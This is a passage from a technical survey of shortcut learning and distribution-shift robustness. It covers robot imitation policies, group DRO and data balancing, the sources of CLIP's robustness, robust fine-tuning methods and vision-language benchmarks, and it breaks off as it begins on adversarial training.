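Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, state the argument in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let d be the decision, e the evidence and s the shortcut. I(d;e) is what the evidence reveals about the decision by itself, and I(d;e|s) is what it adds once the shortcut is known. The chain rule gives the information that both provide together:

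$$I(d;s,e) = I(d;s) + I(d;e\mid s)$$

The redundancy R is the amount by which their separate contributions exceed this joint total:

$$\mathcal{R} = I(d;s) + I(d;e) - I(d;s,e)$$

Substituting the first equation into the second cancels I(d;s) and leaves:

$$I(d;e\mid s) = I(d;e) - \mathcal{R}$$

With two equally likely objects, a clear instruction carries 1 bit. If the instruction always names the larger object, R is also 1 bit and the instruction adds nothing. If it names the larger object 99% of the time, R is 0.92 bits and the instruction adds 0.08. If apparent size were unrelated to the instruction, R would be zero and the instruction would add the whole bit.

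The 0.08 bits are the same quantity as the 0.056 in the table, in different units. The left side of the identity is the difference between the lowest average loss possible with the shortcut alone and the lowest possible with both cues. Every term in the identity depends only on the distribution the examples come from, so the number of examples doesn't affect it.

The left side can be near zero in two ways. Under *collinearity*, R is about as large as I(d;e), because the shortcut already carries everything the evidence does. The wrist camera is one case. Another is a dataset that always pairs each object's name with the same verb. If a policy has only seen bowls picked up, it may grasp a bowl when told to push it. Under *degeneracy*, the decision never varies, so the evidence carries almost no information about it and I(d;e) is near zero. For example, the robot in successful demonstrations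 always lifts after closing its gripper, so the demonstrations give a policy no reason to check whether the gripper is holding anything.

Collinearity is easier to fix than degeneracy. A developer can edit a second object into the wrist image, out of the gripper's way, and keep the recorded action as the correct label. Degeneracy requires recordings of the missing behaviour, such as reopening the gripper after an empty grasp, and relabelling successful demonstrations cannot supply them. In either case, the identity describes only what a network could learn from the data, and the network may fail to use helpful evidence even when I(d;e|s) is large.

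Combining datasets can create collinearity even when each dataset is free of it. Open X-Embodiment pools robot recordings from many sources and has over a million episodes. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three policies trained on it with the instruction to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went to pick up a coke can, a task that appears only in a different part of the collection. To explain such failures, they consider two sub-datasets of equal weight with no viewpoints or tasks in common. Within each one, viewpoint and task are independent. In the pooled data, their normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other), is:

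$$\bar{I} = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

Here C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two sub-datasets, measured as a sum of four entropies. If each laboratory records one task from one viewpoint, C is zero and the correlation is perfect. If all four entropies are 2 bits, C is 8 and the correlation falls to one third. That fall is partly an effect of the normalisation, because the viewpoint still identifies which laboratory made the recording, and this provides one bit of information however varied each laboratory's data is. If both laboratories cover the same tasks from the same viewpoints in the same proportions, the overlap removes this bit and the mutual information is zero.

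Xing and colleagues reproduced the failure on a real robot. They fine-tuned the policy π0 on one instruction recorded from viewpoint A and another recorded from viewpoint B. When they gave it the second instruction from viewpoint A, it carried out the first.

### Scaling demonstrations on a real robot

Liu and colleagues also tested directly whether more demonstrations remove such shortcuts. They fine-tuned π0.5 to put a named object into a named container, with six objects and three containers on the table. One series of models used ordinary demonstrations and the other used the same demonstrations with three changes to the data, a method they call Perturbot:

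- Edited wrist-camera images contain an extra object away from the grasp path.
- Detailed captions replace some short instructions and spell out the operation, the object's distinguishing features and its position.
- Segments of random movement and failed attempts, relabelled with what the robot does in them, replace a fixed share of each batch.

Every model minimises π0.5's own imitation loss and starts from the same checkpoint, with the same batch size and number of optimiser steps.

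A success rate can't show whether a policy uses the evidence, so the team also devised an offline score, GroundFscore. To measure stability, they make an edit to the input that shouldn't change the action, such as adding a distant object, and check how closely the policy keeps to its original action. To measure responsiveness, they make an edit that should change the action by a known amount, such as naming another object, and check how much of that change the policy makes. The score is the harmonic mean of the two. A policy with 0.90 for stability and 0.15 for responsiveness would score 0.26, and one that ignored its input completely would score zero.

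| Demonstrations | Success, vanilla data | Success, changed data | Evidence use, vanilla data | Evidence use, changed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 30% | 48% | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| 250 | 36% | 66% | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 500 | 42% | 84% | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 48% | 96% | 0.25 | 0.66 |

More ordinary demonstrations made the robot better at the task but did little about the shortcuts. Eight times as many raised success by 18 points and evidence use by only 0.04. In separate trials with a distractor near the wrist camera, the failure rate fell only from 74% to 66%. When the gripper closed on nothing, the vanilla policy lifted anyway in 86% of trials with the smallest dataset and 80% with the largest. With the changed data, the failure rate with a distractor fell from 38% to 14%, and the rate of lifting an empty gripper fell from 46% to 18%.

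A policy trained on the changed data with 125 demonstrations did as well as one trained on 1,000 ordinary demonstrations. That count leaves out the 400 recordings of random movement and failed attempts that the changed data also draws on, as well as the edited images and captions. Liu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running matched-data controls for each of the three changes with 500 demonstrations. The vanilla policy succeeded 42% of the time in this setting. The evidence scores below cover only the kind of shortcut that each change targets.

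| Change to the data | Control | Success: control | Success: change | Evidence use: control | Evidence use: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra objects off the grasp path | Noise, cropping and dropout | 44% | 52% | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Extra objects off the grasp path | Extra objects placed anywhere | 40% | 52% | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Detailed captions | Paraphrases | 44% | 54% | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Detailed captions | Irrelevant text of equal length | 44% | 54% | 0.30 | 0.47 |
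| Random and failed segments | Successful demonstrations of equal duration | 46% | 56% | 0.20 | 0.44 |

All three changes together brought success to 84%. Objects placed anywhere sometimes blocked the gripper's path, making the recorded action wrong, which may be why success fell slightly below the vanilla rate. Paraphrases repaired OpenVLA in Li and colleagues' study, where the fault was sensitivity to wording. They did little here because the policy was missing distinctions between objects and operations, which paraphrases don't add.

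The success rates come from only 50 test layouts, so the 95% intervals are wide: 42% ± 14 for the vanilla policy, 52% ± 14 with the extra objects and 84% ± 10 for the full method. The gain from doubling the ordinary demonstrations, 42% to 48%, amounts to three layouts, and the eight-point advantage of the extra objects over noise and cropping amounts to four. Each interval also describes a single trained checkpoint, so it omits variation between training runs. The full method's benefit is too large to be an accident of the test set, but the separate components can't be confidently ranked by success rate.

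The failure trials support the components better. After an empty grasp, the policy trained on random and failed segments lifted 44% of the time, compared with 80% for the policy given extra successful demonstrations. That fits the account of degeneracy, since the added segments contain gripper movements other than a lift. The full method still chose the instructed object in 90% of trials, compared with 88% for the vanilla policy, and lifted objects it had secured in 92%, compared with 94%, so its stability didn't come from ignoring the camera or the instruction.

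GroundFscore calls for some caution because the same team designed the score and the training method, and the score's edits resemble the changes the team made to the data. However, the team used different distractors for training and scoring, and physical objects in the robot trials. Across 36 checkpoints, GroundFscore had a rank correlation of 0.72 with success on the shortcut trials, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success.

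### Minimising the worst group's loss

Changing the data isn't the only way to give the contradicting examples more weight. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks, changes the objective instead. A developer divides the training set into groups, usually one for each combination of label and shortcut, and minimises the highest average loss of any group:

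$$\min_\theta \max_{g} L_g(\theta) = \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta)$$

L_g is the average loss on group g, and the weights q_g are non-negative and sum to 1. The two forms are equal because the weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. At each training step, the algorithm raises the weight of any group with a high loss, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and then updates the model using the weighted loss. This takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

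The robot that misreads 2% of instructions has an average loss of 0.098, compared with 0.056 for the policy that uses only size, so vanilla SFT would select the size policy. But the size policy's loss on contradicting examples is 4.6, while the instruction policy's is 0.098 in both groups, so group DRO would select the instruction policy. Group DRO can't help at 100% agreement, because the contradicting group is then empty and no weighting can make up for the missing examples.

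It also fails when the model memorises the whole training set, because every group's training loss is then close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues showed this on CelebA, Waterbirds and MultiNLI. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds that match the species' habitat in 95% of training images. In MultiNLI (also called MNLI), the shortcut is the link between negation and contradiction. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

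| Dataset | Vanilla SFT, trained to convergence | Group DRO, trained to convergence | Vanilla SFT, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Stopping early keeps the model from memorising the exceptions, so it has to trade accuracy on some groups for accuracy on others. Vanilla SFT then loses accuracy on the small groups, while group DRO protects them but lowers average accuracy by one to three points. A strong penalty on large parameters had a similar effect on the two image datasets. In these tests, a special objective was clearly better than the vanilla loss on the same examples, but only with strong regularisation.

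### Balancing the groups instead

Sagawa and colleagues also tested a simpler baseline, which keeps the vanilla loss and draws training examples from every group equally often. After they tuned all the methods, equal sampling raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA. Group DRO added another 3.4 and 5.6 points, so most of the improvement on the image datasets didn't require the new objective. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did slightly worse than vanilla SFT, and group DRO did about 11 points better.

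Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, studied balancing more thoroughly. They added CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which mentions of identity groups correlate with toxicity, and a still simpler method called subsampling. This cuts every group to the size of the smallest one before training starts, so it is purely a change of data. They gave every method the same 50 random combinations of settings and measured worst-group accuracy:

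| Dataset | Vanilla SFT | Equal sampling | Subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| Average | 73.5% | 78.4% | 78.8% | 80.5% |

Group DRO's lead in the average comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. The smallest Waterbirds group has 56 images, so subsampling leaves only 224 of the 4,795 training images, yet it beats vanilla SFT on the full set by 3.6 points. The examples it removes are the ones that supported the shortcut. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that practitioners should question the habit of collecting more data when worst-group accuracy is the goal.

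MultiNLI may be different because its shortcut is weak. Only about 7% of its training pairs have a negation in the second sentence, so a model has to learn much more than this shortcut to do well. Subsampling discards 96% of the data to remove a minor correlation, whereas group DRO can penalise reliance on negation while still using all the pairs. If this explanation is right, the special objective is most useful where the shortcut affects a small part of a difficult task.

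On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues' tuned vanilla model reached 47.8%, while Idrissi and colleagues' reached 79.7%. That 32-point difference is far larger than the gap between subsampling and group DRO, whichever method was ahead. The second team searched more widely over learning rates and batch sizes, which probably explains much of the difference. Both teams also needed group labels for tuning, because they chose settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues chose them by average accuracy instead, group DRO lost 14.9 points and subsampling lost 10.4. Knowing which validation examples contradicted the shortcut therefore affected accuracy more than the choice between these two methods did.

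Balancing the data can also fail. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, balanced classes rather than groups, which doesn't require knowing the shortcut. When they repeated or upweighted examples from the smaller class, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed over long training runs, often to no better than without balancing. They attribute the collapse to overfitting on the few minority examples used repeatedly in training. Removing examples from the larger class avoided the collapse on CelebA but lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, where it removed landbirds photographed over water, an already small group. They also found that larger pretrained models generally had better worst-group accuracy, but only with suitable balancing.

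Two papers may help explain why so little data can be enough. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that for a support vector machine, a simple type of classifier, discarding data to equalise group sizes can reduce worst-group error when the features have heavy tails, meaning frequent extreme values. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) keeps the trained network and refits only its final layer on held-out data. If refitting that layer is enough for robustness, the earlier layers must already represent the real evidence, and the shortcut's influence comes mainly from the weight the final layer gives it.

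### Group methods in 2025 and 2026

Researchers haven't settled the choice between the two approaches. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) still use Waterbirds and CelebA as standard benchmarks and group DRO as a standard baseline. Much of the recent work deals with practical obstacles. One is the need for group labels on both training and validation data, which *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes are often unavailable. Another is choosing the setting that controls how far the group weights may depart from equality, which usually means training a separate model for each candidate value. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) treats that choice as a second optimisation problem.

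Very small groups are a harder problem. In *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026), which classifies lung scans, the group of women with squamous cell carcinoma has five training examples. With little data and fast weight updates, group DRO can put nearly all its weight on a single difficult group, so the method adds a penalty that pulls the weights back towards equality. The penalty may stabilise training, but five scans can't represent the range of such tumours. Representing that range would require scans from more patients in the group.

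*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the same formula to language-model training, with difficulty levels as the groups. This directs training towards hard problems, which aren't necessarily the ones where a shortcut fails.

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) make a more direct comparison for language models trained on data with a known shortcut, in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They planted misleading patterns, such as an irrelevant date in the correct answer, in 10% or 90% of the training examples. They trained Llama models of three sizes with vanilla SFT and two forms of preference optimisation, DPO and KTO. The preference methods did better on arithmetic problems. Vanilla SFT did better on most questions about a document, scoring about 40% to 48% where the answers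 contained a planted word or date, compared with 30% to 34% for the preference methods. The arithmetic gap appeared even at 10% contamination, so it may reflect how well each method suits the task more than how well it resists shortcuts. The preference methods were also trained on rejected answers, which never contained the planted cue.

One dataset was degenerate because the preferred response to the affected document questions was always "no answer", whatever the document contained. Accuracy dropped sharply when the share of such examples rose from 10% to 90%, and neither preference method prevented the drop.

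## Natural image shifts and the source of CLIP's robustness

Shuieh and colleagues' comparison varied both the training data and the objective, and the same problem arose with CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images and was unusually accurate on shifted versions of ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. For one of these versions, ImageNetV2, researchers collected a new test set by closely following ImageNet's original procedure. Most ImageNet classifiers score about 12 points lower on it than on the original test, but the CLIP models dropped only 6 points. Years of work on special training algorithms had produced no comparable gain.

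CLIP's own objective was an obvious candidate for the cause. An ordinary classifier minimises cross-entropy over a fixed list of classes, whereas CLIP learns to match images with captions. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector of length 1. In a batch of B pairs, let u_i be the vector for the i-th image and v_i the vector for its caption. Leaving out a scaling constant, the contrastive loss is:

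$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(u_i\cdot v_j)} \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(u_j\cdot v_i)}$$

The left-hand sum is low when the model picks the right caption for each image from the B captions in the batch, and the right-hand sum is low when it picks the right image for each caption. To classify a new image, a user writes each class name as a caption, such as "a photo of a lemon", and chooses the caption that best matches the image. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no training on those classes.

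### The same images with two losses

CLIP also differed from ordinary classifiers in its training captions, its use of text at test time, and the number and sources of its training images. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these factors in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They could already discount the number of images because Taori, Miller and their colleagues had shown that training on random subsets of a dataset changes accuracy but not effective robustness (accuracy on shifted data beyond what standard accuracy predicts).

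To test whether CLIP's loss or captions explain its robustness, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet images. They then trained one network on the images and this text with CLIP's loss, and another on the same images and their class labels with cross-entropy. The CLIP-style network scored 31.5% on ImageNet and the classifier 48.7%. But on most shifted test sets, the relationship between standard and shifted accuracy was roughly the same for both kinds of network, and neither came close to the effective robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

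At such low accuracies a benefit might be hard to see, because the lines for different training sets converge towards random guessing. But Fang and colleagues also trained a network with CLIP's loss on all of ImageNet, using "a photo of a" plus the class name as each caption. Its accuracy was 76.6%, about the same as a standard classifier's, and it was no more robust. This is good evidence about the loss but not about captions, because these captions added no information to the class names.

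They then used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. They started from a network pretrained on the images alone with SimCLR, which teaches a network to match two altered versions of the same image. They fine-tuned it with cross-entropy on the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained exactly one ImageNet class name. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% across the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's. SimCLR also uses a contrastive loss, but related contrastive methods gave little or no effective robustness when applied to ImageNet. Changing the text prompts at test time didn't explain CLIP's advantage either.

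Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from the distribution of its training images. They thought the captions helped indirectly, by letting developers use a huge variety of images without giving each one a class label.

The two-by-two comparison of data and loss still lacked an accurate network trained on varied images with cross-entropy alone. Fang and colleagues trained a network this way from scratch on the 1.7 million labelled YFCC images, but its accuracy was too low for a useful comparison with CLIP.

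### Cross-entropy on varied images

Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, came close to filling that gap. They built JANuS, a collection of images from 100 ImageNet classes in which every image has both a class label and a caption, and trained networks on it from scratch with either cross-entropy or CLIP's loss. The results below are for ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained with cross-entropy. "Shifted accuracy" is the average over four shifted test sets.

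| Training images | Approximate number | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 120,000 | 87.0% | 42.4% |
| ImageNet and OpenImages | 240,000 | 90.4% | 51.1% |
| ImageNet and LAION | 480,000 | 90.1% | 57.0% |
| JANuS | 1.2 million | 90.8% | 65.5% |
| JANuS and more YFCC images | 2.4 million | 92.7% | 70.2% |

From the second row to the fourth, shifted accuracy rises by more than 14 points while standard accuracy barely changes. So ordinary cross-entropy can also produce robust networks when the images are suitable. Feuer and colleagues attribute the trend to the quantity of data, but the larger sets also draw on other sources, so quantity and coverage increase together.

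The two losses performed almost equally on small training sets. With about 480,000 images or more, cross-entropy gave higher accuracy on the shifted sets. A model trained with cross-entropy on 2.4 million images roughly matched OpenAI's CLIP, which used the same kind of image encoder and was trained on 400 million images. That comparison favours cross-entropy, though, because Feuer and colleagues had chosen the JANuS images to fit the 100 classes in the test, while OpenAI had trained CLIP for general use.

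Feuer and colleagues also compared over 650 existing models and found that the better loss depended on the label set. CLIP-style models had higher shifted accuracy on the 100 varied classes, while cross-entropy models did better on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on 100 breeds of dog. Captions may not separate similar classes well. When they trained a CLIP-style model without any captions that contained an ImageNet class name, it still correctly classified 33% of images from the varied classes but only 3% of the dog images. Above 400 million training images, the limited evidence slightly favoured CLIP's loss, but no public cross-entropy models were closely comparable.

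Architecture also varied in this larger comparison and had a large effect. VOLO-D5 and VGG-16 were both trained on the same 1.2 million ImageNet images, but their accuracies under shift were 59.4% and 26.6%. Some research also found that captions can matter. Feuer and colleagues cite Santurkar and colleagues (2022), who found that training on images and captions transferred more robustly than SimCLR if the dataset was large and the captions were descriptive and consistent. These experiments all date from 2022 and 2023 and used far less data than the largest models of the time.

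### Choosing sources and adding images

*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) kept CLIP's loss and architecture fixed and varied the source of the training images. Each of the six sources supplied between 5 and 15 million captioned images, and none was best on every shift. Images from the stock-photo site Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while images from Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, which shows household objects from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds.

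Nguyen and colleagues trained models on 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, a collection of web images. The models' effective robustness fell between the levels that each source gave alone. Training on all 30 million images from both sources gave nearly the same result. Widening data coverage with a weaker source can therefore lower effective robustness, even though the additional images still raise accuracy.

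They explain both results with a simple linear classifier. Let Acc_1 be its accuracy on the standard test and Acc_2 its accuracy on the shifted test. In the limit of many examples and many input dimensions, for test k:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_k) = \cos(\theta_k,\theta)\,\rho_k\cdot\frac{\rho\,\alpha}{\xi}$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, which provides the rescaling that makes the points fall on a line. The vectors θ and θ_k are the directions that separate the two classes in the training data and in test k. The numbers ρ and ρ_k measure the strength of the signal relative to the noise in each, α² is the number of training examples per input dimension, and ξ depends on the training algorithm. Dividing the equation for the shifted test by the one for the standard test gives the slope of the line:

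$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_2)}{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_1)} = \frac{\cos(\theta_2,\theta)\,\rho_2}{\cos(\theta_1,\theta)\,\rho_1}$$

The number of examples and the training algorithm cancel out of the slope. If both tests are equally noisy and the cosines are 0.9 for the standard test and 0.6 for the shifted one, the slope is two thirds. A classifier with 84% standard accuracy then has 75% shifted accuracy. Four times as much data raises these to 98% and 91%, but the classifier stays on the same line. A source with equal cosines would have a slope of 1, so a classifier with 84% standard accuracy would also score 84% under the shift. Mixing two sources gives a direction between theirs and therefore an intermediate slope.

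### Pretraining data before and after fine-tuning

The cancellation assumes that a model learns from one distribution, but a fine-tuned model learns from two, and the volume of pretraining data can then change effective robustness. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, pretrained networks on random subsets of ImageNet and of iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. They then fine-tuned every network on iWildCam, a dataset for identifying 182 animal species in pictures from automatic cameras. The shifted test uses pictures from cameras absent from the training set.

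Pretraining on 5,000 images gave about the same effective robustness as no pretraining. Using 25,000 images, only about a fifth of the size of the fine-tuning set, clearly improved it, and larger subsets improved it further. The variety of the images mattered less. When the total was fixed at 60,000 images, using four times as many classes worked no better than using four times as many images per class. Networks pretrained only on inanimate objects were about as robust as those pretrained only on animals, even though the final task was to recognise animals. Replacing ImageNet's 1,000 labels with 232 broader ones reduced effective robustness only slightly.

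A model pretrained on much more data can end up less robust after fine-tuning. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning*, built a benchmark called ImageNet-RIB from eight shifted versions of ImageNet. They fine-tuned a model on one of the eight, measured how its accuracy changed on the other seven, and repeated this for each version. With vanilla fine-tuning, a model pretrained on ImageNet alone gained 1.3 points on average, from about 42% to 43%. A model pretrained on the two billion images of LAION-2B started at about 60% but lost 38.1 points, falling to about 22%.

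The contrastive loss doesn't seem to be the cause. Among CLIP models with the same architecture, accuracy fell by an average of 7.3 points for the model pretrained on 100 million LAION images, 23.8 for the one pretrained on 400 million and 33.0 for the one pretrained on two billion. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned all these models with the same settings, which may suit some better than others, but they report that a much smaller learning rate did not prevent the collapse.

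The size of the fine-tuning set mattered more. Fine-tuning the LAION-2B model on a small number of images from each ImageNet class lowered its accuracy on both ImageNet itself and the shifted sets, and smaller subsets lowered it further. In this case, more examples of the same kind did protect robustness. Ramanujan and colleagues found that more pretraining data helps, but they worked with at most 1.3 million pretraining images and about 129,000 fine-tuning images. Their finding therefore doesn't contradict the drop in accuracy of a model pretrained on billions of images and fine-tuned on a small set.

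### Averaging the old and new weights

Fine-tuning on a large dataset can also reduce robustness, though much less. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned a large CLIP model on all of ImageNet with ordinary cross-entropy. They then averaged its parameters with those of the original model, a method they call WiSE-FT:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

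With α = 0.5, the new parameters are halfway between the two models.

| Test set | Original CLIP | Vanilla fine-tuning | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and so on) | 89.0% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled a ResNet-50) | 77.7% | 65.4% | 79.9% |
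| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4% | 68.6% | 76.9% |

Vanilla fine-tuning helped on ImageNetV2, the test most like the training data, and hurt on the other four. Averaging reversed the damage without additional training, so the 8.3-point gain in shifted accuracy came from neither new data nor a new objective. Averaging may work partly because the two models make different mistakes. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned only the final layer, they found that the original model was more confident on most shifted images and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ordinary images, so the combination tended to follow the more reliable model. A penalty that kept the parameters close to their original values during fine-tuning did not achieve the same balance. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same averaging to language models, but to keep answers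 diverse rather than to withstand shifted inputs.

### Fine-tuning with the pretraining loss

*Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) does change the objective. It turns each class label into a short caption and continues training CLIP with its contrastive loss. The researchers compared this method, FLYP, with alternatives on the same ImageNet images and tuned each method separately. One alternative, LP-FT, keeps cross-entropy but trains a new final layer before updating the rest of the network. The figures below give standard accuracy, then average accuracy on the same five shifted sets, for a smaller CLIP model than the one Wortsman and colleagues used.

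| Method | Loss | Fine-tuned weights | Averaged with the original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla fine-tuning | Cross-entropy | 81.4% / 54.8% | 82.5% / 61.3% |
| LP-FT | Cross-entropy | 81.8% / 60.5% | 82.1% / 61.8% |
| FLYP | Contrastive | 82.6% / 60.2% | 82.9% / 63.2% |

FLYP, which fine-tunes with the pretraining loss, scored 5.4 points higher than vanilla fine-tuning on the shifted sets. But LP-FT gained slightly more with cross-entropy, so most of the benefit didn't require a new loss. After weight averaging, FLYP was 1.4 points ahead of LP-FT and 1.9 ahead of vanilla fine-tuning.

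FLYP also updates the text encoder, which vanilla fine-tuning leaves out, so Goyal and colleagues tested a version that updated both encoders and used the same class captions, but with cross-entropy. It did much worse than FLYP on ImageNet. On iWildCam it was 2 points worse on familiar cameras and 0.6 points worse on new ones, and the second gap is smaller than the uncertainty in FLYP's own score on new cameras. So the loss has some effect of its own, though the evidence is stronger on ImageNet than on iWildCam. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the benefit comes from matching pretraining exactly, because even a seemingly sensible correction to the loss lowered accuracy. If they are right, language models may already have this advantage, since vanilla SFT uses the same next-token loss as their pretraining.

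Hwang and colleagues' benchmark is a harder test of how well such methods preserve robustness because its fine-tuning sets are small. The table gives the average change in accuracy on the other shifted sets for two of their models.

| Fine-tuning method | Pretrained on ImageNet | Pretrained on LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | +1.3 | −38.1 |
| LP-FT | +2.3 | −37.1 |
| Weight averaging | +3.6 | −21.6 |
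| EWC | +2.8 | −12.5 |
| Final layer only | +0.7 | −2.0 |

Weight averaging prevented less than half of the LAION-2B model's loss of robustness. EWC did better by adding a penalty to the training objective for changing the parameters that mattered most for earlier training. This penalty clearly helped on identical data. Training only the final layer preserved still more robustness, but models trained this way tended to do worse on the fine-tuning task.

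### Domain generalisation and the choice of settings

The results for LP-FT and FLYP depend heavily on which version of ordinary training serves as the baseline. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found the same in domain generalisation, where a model trains on data from several environments and has to predict in a new one. Earlier papers had used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings, so their results weren't comparable. Carefully tuned ordinary training matched the special algorithms in DomainBed, a shared testbed that compares nine algorithms under three rules for choosing among trained models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm is incomplete without such a rule, because a developer has no data from the new environment to tune on.

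Wortsman and colleagues found that this matters for pretrained models too. Fine-tuning CLIP with two different learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points. Someone who chose the learning rate by ImageNet accuracy alone could easily end up with the less robust model.

Goyal and colleagues reproduce an iWildCam leaderboard that illustrates a related difficulty. Ordinary training with a large vision transformer scored 41.4 on new cameras, while ABSGD, a method that reweights training examples, scored 33.0 with a much smaller ResNet-50. The networks differ so much that we can infer little about the objectives from this gap.

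*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) offers a possible reason why special objectives often fail to beat ordinary training. Many of them minimise the sum of the usual training loss and a penalty meant to improve performance in new environments. The optimiser can lower this sum by reducing the penalty while the training loss rises, which may hurt accuracy in both familiar and new environments. The paper proposes minimising the penalty only among solutions where the training loss has already converged.

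### Ordinary image changes in current models

Current vision-language models answer questions as well as classify images, and they can sometimes answer correctly without the image. Saxena and colleagues therefore also removed the image in VLM-RobustBench, their 2026 benchmark of altered images. They use the term visual gain for the difference in accuracy with and without the image, which measures how much a model benefits from it. Their main comparison tested nine models on MMBench, which relies heavily on visual perception, and on MMMU-Pro, which requires more expert reasoning.

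The largest drops were on MMBench, where the most harmful change lowered each model's score by 26 to 34 points. These drops came mainly from changes to the image's geometry or resolution, such as enlarging or warping it. Most mild alterations did little harm. Turning the image upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 severe distortions, although it can also change the correct answer to a question about position. Larger models were not reliably more robust. In the Qwen3-VL family, the worst drop was 26.3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 29.4 for the 30-billion-parameter one.

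A small drop in score doesn't always mean that a model is robust. On MMMU-Pro, the smallest Qwen model scored 31.5% with the original images and 24.4% with none, a visual gain of only 7.1 points. The worst alteration lowered its score by 7.4 points, which removed the entire benefit of having an image. On MMBench, the worst alteration lowered its score by 26.3 points, but that was only 55% of its visual gain of 48.2 points.

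Saxena and colleagues tested models that were already trained and that differ in their data, training and architecture, so their results can't show which of these causes the weakness. They recommend training that puts more emphasis on changes in resolution and geometry.

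## More data and adversarial training against worst-case image perturbations

Saxena and colleagues measured damage from a fixed list of distortions, but an attacker who searches for the most harmful change to each image needs to alter it far less. Songlong Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the original CLIP model on 14 datasets for *Finetune Like You Pretrain: Boosting Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness in Vision-language Models*. The model classified 62% of clean images correctly on average, but only 0.05% when an attacker could change every colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, by at most one unit. The training that made CLIP unusually robust to natural shifts gave it practically no protection against this attack.

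### The min-max objective and one training step

Adversarial training puts the attacker's search inside the objective. In the form that Madry and colleagues made standard in 2017, it reads:

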